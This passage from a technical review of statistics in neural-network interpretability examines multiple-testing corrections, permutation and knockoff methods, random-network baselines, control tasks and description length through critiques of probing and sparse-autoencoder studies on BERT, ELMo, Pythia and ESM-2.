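With independent scores, this test is almost the same as Bonferroni. It is equivalent to comparing the original p-values with 0.0085, and rejects for layers 6 and 8. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent threshold is about 0.023, and the test also rejects for layers 10 and 12. It then rejects as many times as Benjamini-Hochberg, with the stronger guarantee. This test seems the best default for the layers of one network if retraining the probes is feasible.

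### The number of shuffles

To reject anything with a Bonferroni correction, a researcher needs the lowest p-value that B shuffles allow to be a/m or less:

1/(B + 1) ≤ a/m, or B + 1 ≥ m/a

At the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction requires at least 259 shuffles for 13 layers, 2,879 for 144 heads and 199,679 for 9,984 neurons. With fewer, no result can be significant, however strong the effect. Holm's procedure has the same requirement, because its first threshold is also 5% divided by the number of tests. Zhao's study of states of mind ran ten tests with 200 shuffles, just above the 199 it would have needed. The maximum-statistic test compares its p-values with 5% directly, so it needs at least 19 shuffles for any number of layers, although a precise p-value takes many more.

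Benjamini-Hochberg can work with fewer shuffles if many features have small p-values. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If k of the m features tested have this p-value, they pass at a false discovery rate of q when 1/(B + 1) ≤ k × q/m, so k has to be at least m/(q(B + 1)).

### Neurons that several languages share

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, used Holm's procedure when testing whether multilingual models store the same grammatical information in the same neurons for different languages. They studied multilingual BERT and two sizes of a similar model called XLM-R, with text in 43 languages. For each language and grammatical category, they trained a linear probe, picked the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer, and counted how many each pair of languages shared. Their null hypothesis was that the two sets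 of neurons were chosen independently at random.

Two random sets of 50 out of 768 neurons share 3.3 on average. In a single test, an overlap of at least seven neurons would be significant at the 5% level. For part of speech there were 861 pairs of languages. If these form one family of tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/861, or about 0.00006, and a pair must share at least 12 neurons to meet it. A permutation test would need at least 17,219 shuffles to produce a p-value that small, but there is also an exact formula for random sets of neurons.

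After correction, the overlap for part of speech was significant in 4% of the pairs for multilingual BERT, 27% for the smaller XLM-R and 70% for the larger one. The correction makes these results hard to attribute to chance, and Holm's guarantee holds even though the pairs are not independent (each language appears in 41 of them). But the percentages don't estimate how many pairs share neurons, because a pair with ten neurons in common would have missed the threshold. The 4% may therefore be due more to low statistical power than to multilingual BERT itself. The larger XLM-R also has more neurons per layer (1,024), which lowers the overlap expected by chance and makes the same overlap more significant.

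The null hypothesis is also quite weak. Some neurons might be useful to a probe for almost any feature, for example because they vary more than the others, and would then appear in every language's top 50. That would make the overlap significant without showing that the shared neurons are specific to part of speech. Comparing the neurons for part of speech in one language with those for, say, tense in another would help separate these explanations.

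### False discovery control over thousands of features

Many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each number corresponds to one recognisable concept.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) extracted 10,240 such features per layer from ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict where in a protein the feature is active from the local shape of the folded chain. They compared the classifier's score with the scores from 100 shuffles and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. Shape significantly predicted activity for 84% of features in layer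 2, 93% in layer 4 and 94% in layer 6.

With 100 shuffles and the added 1 in the p-value formula, at least 2,028 of the 10,240 features have to reach the minimum p-value of 1/101 before any is significant. Far more did, but in a layer with only 50 shape-related features, none would have been significant. The correction also had little effect here, because the procedure rejected about 90% of the hypotheses, which put its threshold at about 0.045, close to the uncorrected 0.05. False discovery control is meant to work this way, since a few hundred errors are a small share of 9,000 findings.

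Most of the significant associations were weak. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and was around 0.01 for a random one, because features are active at only about 1% of positions. Depending on the layer, between 82% and 95% of the significant features scored below 0.3, so Setlur and colleagues focus on those that scored higher.

A more serious concern is that the p-values are probably too small. The researchers shuffled single positions within each protein, but the classifier describes each position by a window of 21 amino acids, so the windows of adjacent positions share 20 of them. Some of the features in the paper's examples are also active over whole stretches of a protein. The shuffled scores therefore probably vary too little, as in the brain studies that shuffled individual words. Retraining the classifiers on shuffled labels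 in layer 4 reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3%, but that check addresses the classifier's flexibility, not the dependence between neighbouring positions.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to find the ones that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The method goes as follows:

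1. For every feature, generate a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but is created without using the labels.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the labels from the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

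If a feature adds nothing to the others, it and its knockoff are interchangeable in the regression, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many useless features are above t. Enkhbayar tested 512 features with q set to 10% and selected 129 at a threshold of 0.158. The rule implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below.

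The method guarantees only that the share of false discoveries, averaged over many repetitions, is at most 10%. This is weaker than parts of the paper suggest, such as Enkhbayar's statement that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. The average would be 10% even if every discovery were false in one study out of ten and none were false in the other nine.

The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, although the paper elsewhere describes the method as free of assumptions about normality. A Gaussian fits sparse features poorly. For example, one of the ten strongest selections was exactly zero in 95% of the sentences. The false discovery rate may still be close to 10%, but the paper contains no test on data with a known answer. An easy check would be to run the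 procedure on shuffled labels, where it should select at least one feature in no more than 10% of runs.

The method may leave out a useful feature because its signal is too weak to detect or because it is too similar to other features. This may be true of some of the 75% of features that the paper says carry no relevant signal. The paper also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading. But useless features should produce some negative values by chance, and the method relies on this, so a negative W does not by itself show that a feature is misleading.

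The 512 features were the most active of 32,768. Selecting them didn't involve the labels, so it doesn't invalidate the error rate, but the results apply only to those 512.

### Testing groups of neurons from the top down

Correlated neurons cause a different problem for tests that measure what each neuron adds to the rest of the layer. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, neither adds much once the other is included, so a researcher who tests them separately may miss both. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a procedure that tests groups of neurons first and then narrows the search.

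CUTTIE starts by arranging a layer's M neurons in a tree. The whole layer is at the top, each group splits into two smaller ones, and neurons with strongly correlated activations stay together until near the bottom. The null hypothesis for a group C is that its neurons carry no information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer carries. The researcher tests the whole layer, and moves down to a smaller group only after rejecting the hypothesis for the group that contains it. The rule is to reject if

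p_C × M / |C| ≤ a

where |C| is the number of neurons in the group. In a BERT layer with 768 neurons and a 5% level, the whole layer needs a p-value of 0.05, a group of 96 neurons needs 0.00625, and a single neuron needs about 0.00007, the same as with Bonferroni.

The procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below a. Its first error must be to reject a group whose null hypothesis is true and that isn't part of a larger group with a true null hypothesis. Such groups do not overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M, and their significance levels, each a × |C|/M, add up to at most a.

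This argument holds only if the researcher builds the tree from data not used in the tests and each p-value is valid. The second condition is harder to meet. CUTTIE uses regressions to predict both the target and the group's activations from the rest of the layer, then checks whether the residuals are correlated. If the regressions are inaccurate, the test can reject true null hypotheses too often, a limitation of conditional independence tests discussed in a later section.

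The simulations used random DNA sequences with 32 short patterns inserted, 16 of which affected the outcome. Each of the 32 neurons in a hand-built layer detected one pattern. In 200 runs per setting, CUTTIE's family-wise error rate stayed close to the intended 5%, with a simulation error of about 1.5 percentage points. In the basic setting, its power approached 100% with 2,000 or more sequences, half of which were used to build the tree.

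A selection of the 16 most active neurons included an irrelevant one in almost every run. Testing each neuron separately had an error rate close to 100% once some irrelevant patterns tended to occur together with relevant ones. The irrelevant neurons then did predict the outcome, so it would have been correct to reject the hypothesis that they were independent of it. These rejections count as errors only under the stricter hypothesis that the neurons add no information about the outcome beyond what the other neurons provide.

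Testing groups helped when pairs of relevant neurons had a correlation of 0.9. CUTTIE located the information in almost every pair at all sample sizes, from 200 sequences upwards, whereas testing neurons one by one, conditional on the others, needed 2,000 sequences. For single neurons, CUTTIE cannot be more powerful than this one-by-one test, because it uses the same threshold and also requires all the larger groups to pass.

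The simulation favoured the method in one respect, because the outcome depended linearly on the neurons, which the regressions could easily capture. The paper also applies CUTTIE to a trained network that predicts DNA activity in zebrafish. CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 neurons, and many of those selected matched known DNA motifs. These matches are encouraging, but the error rate cannot be checked because it is unknown which neurons should have been selected. Nobody has yet shown how well the regressions work on the activations of a language model.

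### Choosing neurons and then testing them

Researchers often search for the best layer or neurons and then report only the best score. If they use the same data to choose and to score, the score is too high. The best of 13 independent probes that guess randomly between two labels gets 52.6% of 1,000 words right on average, almost the 52.7% needed for significance at the 5% level in a single test. The best of 768 gets about 55%, which would have a p-value below 0.001 if it were the only probe tested.

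Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem from multiple testing. A correction limits how many noise voxels pass the threshold, but the effect sizes of the voxels that pass are still inflated, because they passed partly by luck. Researchers usually solve this by selecting on one part of the data and testing on another. A researcher who picks layer 6 on a validation set and then tests only that layer on new sentences needs no correction for the other 12 layers. When data are scarce, a permutation test can repeat the selection in every shuffle, as the maximum-statistic test does for the best layer.

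The bias shrinks as the test set grows. Liu and colleagues' 96.95% for layer 6 is the highest of 13 scores. But with 10,000 independent test words, choosing the best of 13 equally good layers would add only about 0.3 percentage points. In the study of shared neurons, Stańczak and colleagues chose each set of 50 by how well the probe did on the test set. An accuracy computed on the same test set would be too high, but choosing neurons this way shouldn't affect the overlap between languages much, because each language had its own data.

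Researchers commonly use one probe both to rank neurons and to show that the top-ranked ones are informative. Even on new data, a high score may then reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated probe quality from ranking quality by giving each probe the rankings produced by other methods, along with reversed and random rankings. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical feature and layer in multilingual BERT.

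In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than a random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as hoped. In the rest, one probe did better with random neurons, or even neurons from a reversed ranking, than the other probe did with its own top choices. Most of the part-of-speech combinations were in this group. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to a probe memorising the labels of individual words, which works well for part of speech.

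If a probe reaches 90% accuracy with 50 selected neurons, that does not show that those neurons are where BERT encodes part of speech. The relevant null hypothesis is that 50 random neurons would do as well with the same probe, and a researcher can test it by drawing many random sets. With the same probe, the rankings did generally beat random ones.

The neurons most useful to a probe also differed from those that most affected the model's predictions. A simple ranking by the difference between class averages usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests. But when Antverg and Belinkov shifted the chosen neurons towards a different value of the feature, this ranking was usually the most effective at changing the feature in the predicted word without otherwise changing the word.

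### Analytic choices that nobody counts

Corrections work only if they include every test the researcher would have been willing to report. Someone who tries three types of probe, 13 layers and two ways of combining word pieces has 78 possible results. If these results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 98%. They are strongly correlated, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the best result will assume it is 5%. This can happen even when the researcher is honest, because each choice may seem reasonable at the time and people tend to stop adjusting an analysis once it works.

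*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much reasonable choices can change a conclusion about a network. It studied circuits rather than probes. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that is supposed to explain a behaviour. Here the network was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the behaviour was completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to" with the right name.

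Mahale varied seven choices, including how to find the circuit, how to switch off connections, the metric and the random seed, using only options from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, that the circuit was widely distributed and mainly in the early layers, came from 41% of the combinations. The second most common, that it was sparse and in the late layers, came from 28%. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. The choice of metric had the most influence, but even when it was fixed, 59.4% of pairs still led to different statements. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

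Part of the disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still led to different statements about which layers matter. But this average includes the largest circuits, which involve nearly every component and all led to the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, 34% to 58% of pairs led to different statements, depending on circuit size.

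These percentages are not Type I error rates, because the study tests no null hypothesis about any single circuit. Different methods may also measure different things, so two conflicting statements are not necessarily both wrong. At equal size, the circuits agreed more often than random ones would, so the methods do detect something about the network. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the circuits came from a single metric because the others often produced none. Still, an analyst who expected either the early or the late layers to matter could have found a published method to support that.

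The best protection is to choose the analysis before seeing the results, as Mahale did, and to test the chosen combination once on new data. A researcher who wants to explore can instead list all 78 combinations in advance and run the maximum-statistic test over the whole list, which compares the best result on the real data with the best result from each shuffle. The p-value is then valid for the best combination, as long as the list includes every combination the researcher tried.

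## Does the result survive comparison with random networks and control tasks?

Suppose a probe predicts part of speech from layer 6 of BERT, and the result passes a valid permutation test with grouped splits and a correction for the number of layers. An untrained copy of BERT would probably pass the same test. To claim that training made part of speech easier to decode, a researcher has to run the same probe on networks with random weights and reject the hypothesis that the trained network does no better. Control tasks help check whether the probe has simply memorised which tag goes with which word.

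### Why untrained networks score well

An untrained copy of BERT gives each of the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in its vocabulary a random vector of 768 numbers. Random vectors with this many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Each word therefore has its own recognisable direction, and most English words have a usual part of speech.

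A very simple probe scales all the word vectors to length 1, then subtracts the sum of the training verbs' vectors from the sum of the training nouns' vectors to get a vector w. It classifies a word with vector x as a noun when w·x is positive. For a noun from the training set, the word's own vector contributes 1 to w·x, and every other training word contributes a random amount of about 0.036, positive or negative. With 100 training words, these random amounts add up to a standard deviation of 0.36, so the probe is right on more than 99% of the words. With 800 words, the standard deviation is about 1.02 and the probe is right on about 84%. A properly trained linear probe would do better.

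For a word outside the training set, the contribution of 1 is missing, so this probe does no better than guessing. Random word vectors let a probe look up the class of a word from the training set, but they don't place similar words near each other. Holding out whole word types should therefore lower an untrained network's score much more than a trained network's.

The layers above the word vectors preserve much of this information. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random square matrix M. Such a matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so

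w·x = (wM⁻¹)·(Mx)

For every linear probe on the input, there is a linear probe on the output that makes the same predictions. BERT's layers also contain nonlinear steps, which can make information harder to read. But each layer adds its result to its input, so the word's original vector remains part of the sum. Attention also mixes in the vectors of other words, which gives even a random network some information about context.

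### Early comparisons

In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues published ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, including sentence length and the tense of the main verb. They also found that encoders with random weights often did far better than the majority baseline. The same year, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared trained and untrained recurrent networks on part of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports that their untrained networks scored almost as high as the trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had much less training data.

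Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and these probes did best on the untrained networks. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage on part of speech came from linguistic knowledge, because the untrained networks made it easier to memorise words. Their results also explain why the size of the probe's training set matters. With enough examples, a probe can learn the tags of nearly all common words one at a time, so a better representation improves its accuracy very little.

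Hewitt and Liang's experiments include a similar comparison for ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads sentences in both directions with a recurrent network. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second and 96.3% from an untrained recurrent network. All three would easily have passed a test against chance. But the untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so the comparison measures only what training added in the layers above them. Randomizing the word vectors too would give a weaker baseline, and the comparison would then measure what training added to the whole network.

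### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several variants:

- the models at initialisation, before any training
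- models whose weights they replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, matrix by matrix
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of a word

They scored the features with a common automated method. A large language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. It then sees passages with certain words marked and judges from the explanation which markings are correct. The score is the AUROC of these judgements, averaged over 100 features from each autoencoder.

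For the largest Pythia model, the trained and randomised variants had overlapping scores at all depths, while the control stayed near chance. This supports the account of random networks given above, because the features remain easy to explain when the network's weights are random but not when a word's vector changes each time it appears.

The features did differ between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to only one word. In the trained models, it rose from the early to the late layers. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so many of their features probably detected single words. For such a feature, "active on the word 'love'" is an accurate explanation and gets a high score, but it describes nothing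 that the network learned. The researchers therefore claim only that the average score does not show anything more in trained models, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing more there.

Other results limit this finding. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks for the smallest Pythia models. In a study of chess-playing networks, autoencoders recovered considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts appear rarely and this sparse structure follows meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

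In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. One baseline used fixed random directions to represent the features, and another used fixed random weights to determine when each feature is active. On Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, they report that the baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and in targeted edits of the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

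A third baseline was only partly random. Its feature directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can end up with a similarity of about 0.6 to it. All the baselines probably also benefit from having so many features. With 73,728 random directions in one layer of Gemma, some will track almost any concept by chance, as in the earlier examples of choosing the best of many neurons.

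The researchers also generated artificial activations from 3,200 features. In the more realistic of two settings, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. This is better evidence than the comparison on language models because the true features are known.

### Control tasks

A random-network baseline changes the representation and keeps the task. Hewitt and Liang proposed the opposite, which is to keep the representation and give the probe a meaningless task that it can solve only by memorising words. For a vocabulary of five words, the procedure is:

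1. List the word types: "the", "dog", "cat", "runs" and "sleeps".
2. Draw a random tag for each type, with the same tag frequencies as in the real task. Suppose the draw gives "the" verb, "dog" noun, "cat" determiner, "runs" noun and "sleeps" determiner.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's random tag. "The dog runs" becomes verb, noun, noun, and "the cat sleeps" becomes verb, determiner, determiner.
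4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations with these tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

"Dog" and "cat" are both nouns, but their random tags are unrelated, so part of speech doesn't help the probe predict them. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. At best, it tags every word type from the training set correctly and performs at chance on the rest.

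A control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can beat chance by memorising words. An ordinary permutation test shuffles tags token by token. "Dog" can then get different tags in different sentences, so memorising words doesn't help and the probe scores near chance.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer with up to 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, and obtained these results for part of speech:

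| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions in the activations | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

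All six probes do almost equally well on the real task, but their capacity to memorise differs greatly. A probe with 1,000 hidden units could learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every common word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that the layer organises words by class. Making the hidden layer much smaller limited memorisation while barely lowering accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not limit memorisation, although it was the most popular way of restraining probes.

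In a harder task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task assigns each word type a target, which is either itself or the first or last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer got 93.0% on this control and 92.3% on the real task. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0% on the real task but had a selectivity of 6.6. The more flexible probe may be reading nonlinear information about syntax or making better use of word identity, and selectivity alone can't show which.

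Hewitt and Liang also found that the probe with a hidden layer often tagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, whereas the treebank counts them as singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe with a hidden layer separately detected a plural ending and a proper noun, and then combined them itself.

### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

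Selectivity changed the ranking of ELMo's layers:

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

The more flexible probe scores slightly lower on the second layer than on the untrained network. A researcher who used only the random-network baseline would conclude that training added nothing to that layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on the untrained network relies on word identity, which is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe on that layer must be using something that emerged in training.

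The argument is plausible, but selectivity is a measure of memorisation, and high selectivity does not exclude a confound that many words share. A probe has to recognise the exact word to do well on the control task, but it can predict part of speech from less information. In the earlier example, a layer records only word endings, and a probe can use them to guess noun or verb correctly 70% of the time. Because many words share each ending, the probe would get little more than 50% on a control task with random noun and verb labels. Its selectivity would be almost 20 points, although the layer contains no information about word class beyond what the endings provide.

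The untrained network in the table has a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, even though it has learned nothing about how words behave in sentences. Its word vectors are trained, however, and already place words of the same class near each other, which helps the probe predict real tags but not random ones. The selectivity of 26.0 for ELMo's first layer is therefore less impressive than it would be if the untrained network scored zero.

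Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe. In the first table, it ranges from 4.1 to 33.0 for the same ELMo layer. Researchers can compare layers only if they fix the type of probe, its size and the amount of training data. Whether a probe is selective enough is a judgement, because selectivity has no natural cutoff. It also has no p-value or stated error rate, because a single control task is only one draw of random tags.

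Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the most accurate probe also conflicts with choosing probes by selectivity. If a researcher wants to estimate how much information a layer contains, a probe that memorises well is a better probe. Restricting the probe makes sense only if the claim is about how easily information can be read from the layer, and the researcher then needs a way to measure that ease.

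### Description length

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed such a measure. Suppose two people have BERT's representations of a text, but only one has the tags and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the representations make the tags easy to predict, a short message is enough. The length of the message reflects both how well a probe predicts the tags and how much effort it takes to reach that performance.

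One version, online coding, works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into consecutive blocks, each larger than the last.
2. Send the tags of the first block without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits per word for K possible tags.
3. Train a probe on everything sent so far. The receiver can train an identical one.
4. Use the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A tag to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
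5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the data.

If the blocks end at words t₁, t₂, ..., t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(tags of block i + 1 | representations), summed over i = 1, ..., S − 1

where p_i is the prediction of a probe trained on the first t_i words. For example, take 10,000 words that are nouns or verbs, and send them in two blocks. The first 1,000 words cost 1 bit each. If a probe trained on them gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9, the other 9,000 words cost 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 2,370 bits. With a representation that only allows a probability of 0.6 at that stage, the total is about 7,630 bits. Two probes trained on all the data might still reach the same accuracy on a held-out set, so accuracy would hide the difference.

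Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a probe with two hidden layers. Sending all the training tags without any prediction would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Length, real task | Length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
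| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is negative. This happens because each word has a single fixed vector and its random tag depends only on the word. But the random tags take almost twice as many bits to send, because the probe has to learn them word by word, while the real tags follow patterns it can learn from fewer examples. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits.

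Voita and Titov also report that description length was more stable than accuracy when they changed the size of the probe. They developed the measure partly because accuracy often differs so little between trained and random networks. It reflects Zhang and Bowman's observation, because a good representation helps most on the small early blocks.

However, neither description length nor selectivity can distinguish a layer that encodes part of speech from one that encodes only a correlated feature, such as word endings. A probe can learn from very few examples that words ending in "-tion" are nouns, so a layer that records endings would also produce a short message. Description length also depends on the type of probe and the sizes of the blocks. A short message is not evidence about the effect of training until the researcher compares it with the message for a random network.

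### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a hypothesis test. Its opening example is a BERT with random weights. The researchers averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive (at the 5% level, without correction for multiple tests). A simple probe also predicted this better than chance.

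These two results have different causes. The paper notes that the correlations would not be expected to survive a correction, so they resemble the significant voxels in the dead salmon. The probe's success, however, need not be a Type I error. Unlike the salmon, which could not have understood the photographs, the random BERT did receive the reviews, and its averaged vectors still reflect whether words like "terrible" occur in them. For this network, the true null hypothesis is the one about training, which a test against chance doesn't address.

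The proposed test re-initialises the network B times, trains the same probe on each copy, and ranks the trained network's score among the random ones, using the p-value formula with the added 1. The first version of the paper used 20 random networks for each of three experiments, all with ten-fold cross-validation:

| Feature | Network | Data | Random part | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
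| Positive or negative review | BERT-base | 1,000 IMDb sentences | Whole network | No layer significant |
| Part of speech | BERT-base | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a news dataset | Whole network | Only the middle layers significant |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Place names | All layers above the word vectors | Final layers significant |

For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, so the choice of null hypothesis reversed the conclusion. For part of speech, the trained network's advantage was also much smaller over random networks than over the majority baseline.

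The third experiment follows up a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers fitted ridge regressions to predict coordinates from the activations for each place name. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version gave 0.12 for the word vectors but described 0.38 as a decrease.) The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the final layers their score was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks' average.

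That number is large mostly because the random networks' scores differed so little from each other. If the gap in R² were 0.1, for instance, 25 standard deviations would mean that the random scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Readers need the gap itself to judge how much geographic information the layers added.

### How much the test can establish

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20, since a single match raises the p-value to 0.095. The sentiment result thus implies that at each layer at least one random network did as well as the trained one. The random networks may still have done worse on average, and the paper reports that the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

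The researchers tested about 12 layers in each BERT experiment. After a Bonferroni correction, a layer would need a p-value of 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which requires at least 239 random networks. The revised version uses 100, so its p-values can't go below 1/101, or about 0.0099. No layer in either version could have been significant after correction, however well the trained network did. The middle layers are therefore significant for part of speech only without the correction that the paper recommends elsewhere. If training had added nothing at any layer, 12 uncorrected tests would still produce 0.57 significant layers on average.

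Researchers who cannot run 239 random networks could use the maximum-statistic test instead, with random networks in place of shuffles. Nineteen random networks are then enough to reach p = 0.05, although a single one that scores as high as the trained network would again prevent significance.

The first version of the paper also claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if all the weights are re-initialised. This is too strong, because if the trained network were replaced with a random one, the test would still find it significant at any given layer in one case out of 21. The test limits how often such errors happen, as a significance test should, but does not eliminate them.

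A less obvious problem is that all 21 networks classify the same words. The p-value is valid for testing whether the trained network is just another draw from the random ones, but researchers usually want to make a claim about accuracy on new text. Suppose that the trained and random networks are all 90% accurate on English in general, that the random ones fail on nearly the same words as each other, and that the trained one fails on different words. In a sample of 7,000 independent words, the trained network would typically score about 0.5 percentage points above or below the random networks, which would hardly differ among themselves. It would therefore beat all 20 almost half the time. Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, and the choice of words would not explain a gap of several points. If the gap is small, researchers should resample the words as well as the networks.

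The choice of random network matters too. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, models with re-randomised weights resembled trained models more closely than models at initialisation did. They suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which the re-randomised models keep. A trained network could therefore outperform the same network at initialisation partly because its activations have a more convenient scale. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the other weights narrows the comparison to what the later layers learned, which is more relevant to a claim about layer 6 of BERT.

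*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further comparisons, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons because it spreads each neuron's information over many others. An ordinary linear probe, however, can rotate its weights to match, so its scores on the rotated activations would equal the real score, apart from small numerical differences. The p-value would then be close to 1 whatever the layer contained, which makes the comparison useless for such probes.

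A layer that fails the test may still encode the feature. The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own results. The outer layers of BERT did not significantly outperform random networks on part of speech in the 500 sentences, but Liu and colleagues' probe tagged 96.09% of words correctly from layer 12. A real difference is hard to detect when the sample is small, when there are few random networks, or when word identity is nearly enough to solve the task.

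Passing the test shows that training made part of speech easier to decode, but not that the layer encodes it. Training could improve the score by grouping words that occur in similar contexts, as GloVe does, without representing how a word functions in a particular sentence. A network can also fail the test and still encode a feature. BERT adds a vector for each word's position to its input, and a random copy does the same, so a probe could read the position from either. If the trained network did no better than the random one, that would not mean that BERT doesn't encode word order.

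## How do correlated features lead to false claims of encoding?

A probe can outperform chance, random-network and control-task baselines by detecting a confound, a property that correlates with the feature and could produce the score by itself. More data makes the resulting claim of encoding look more certain.

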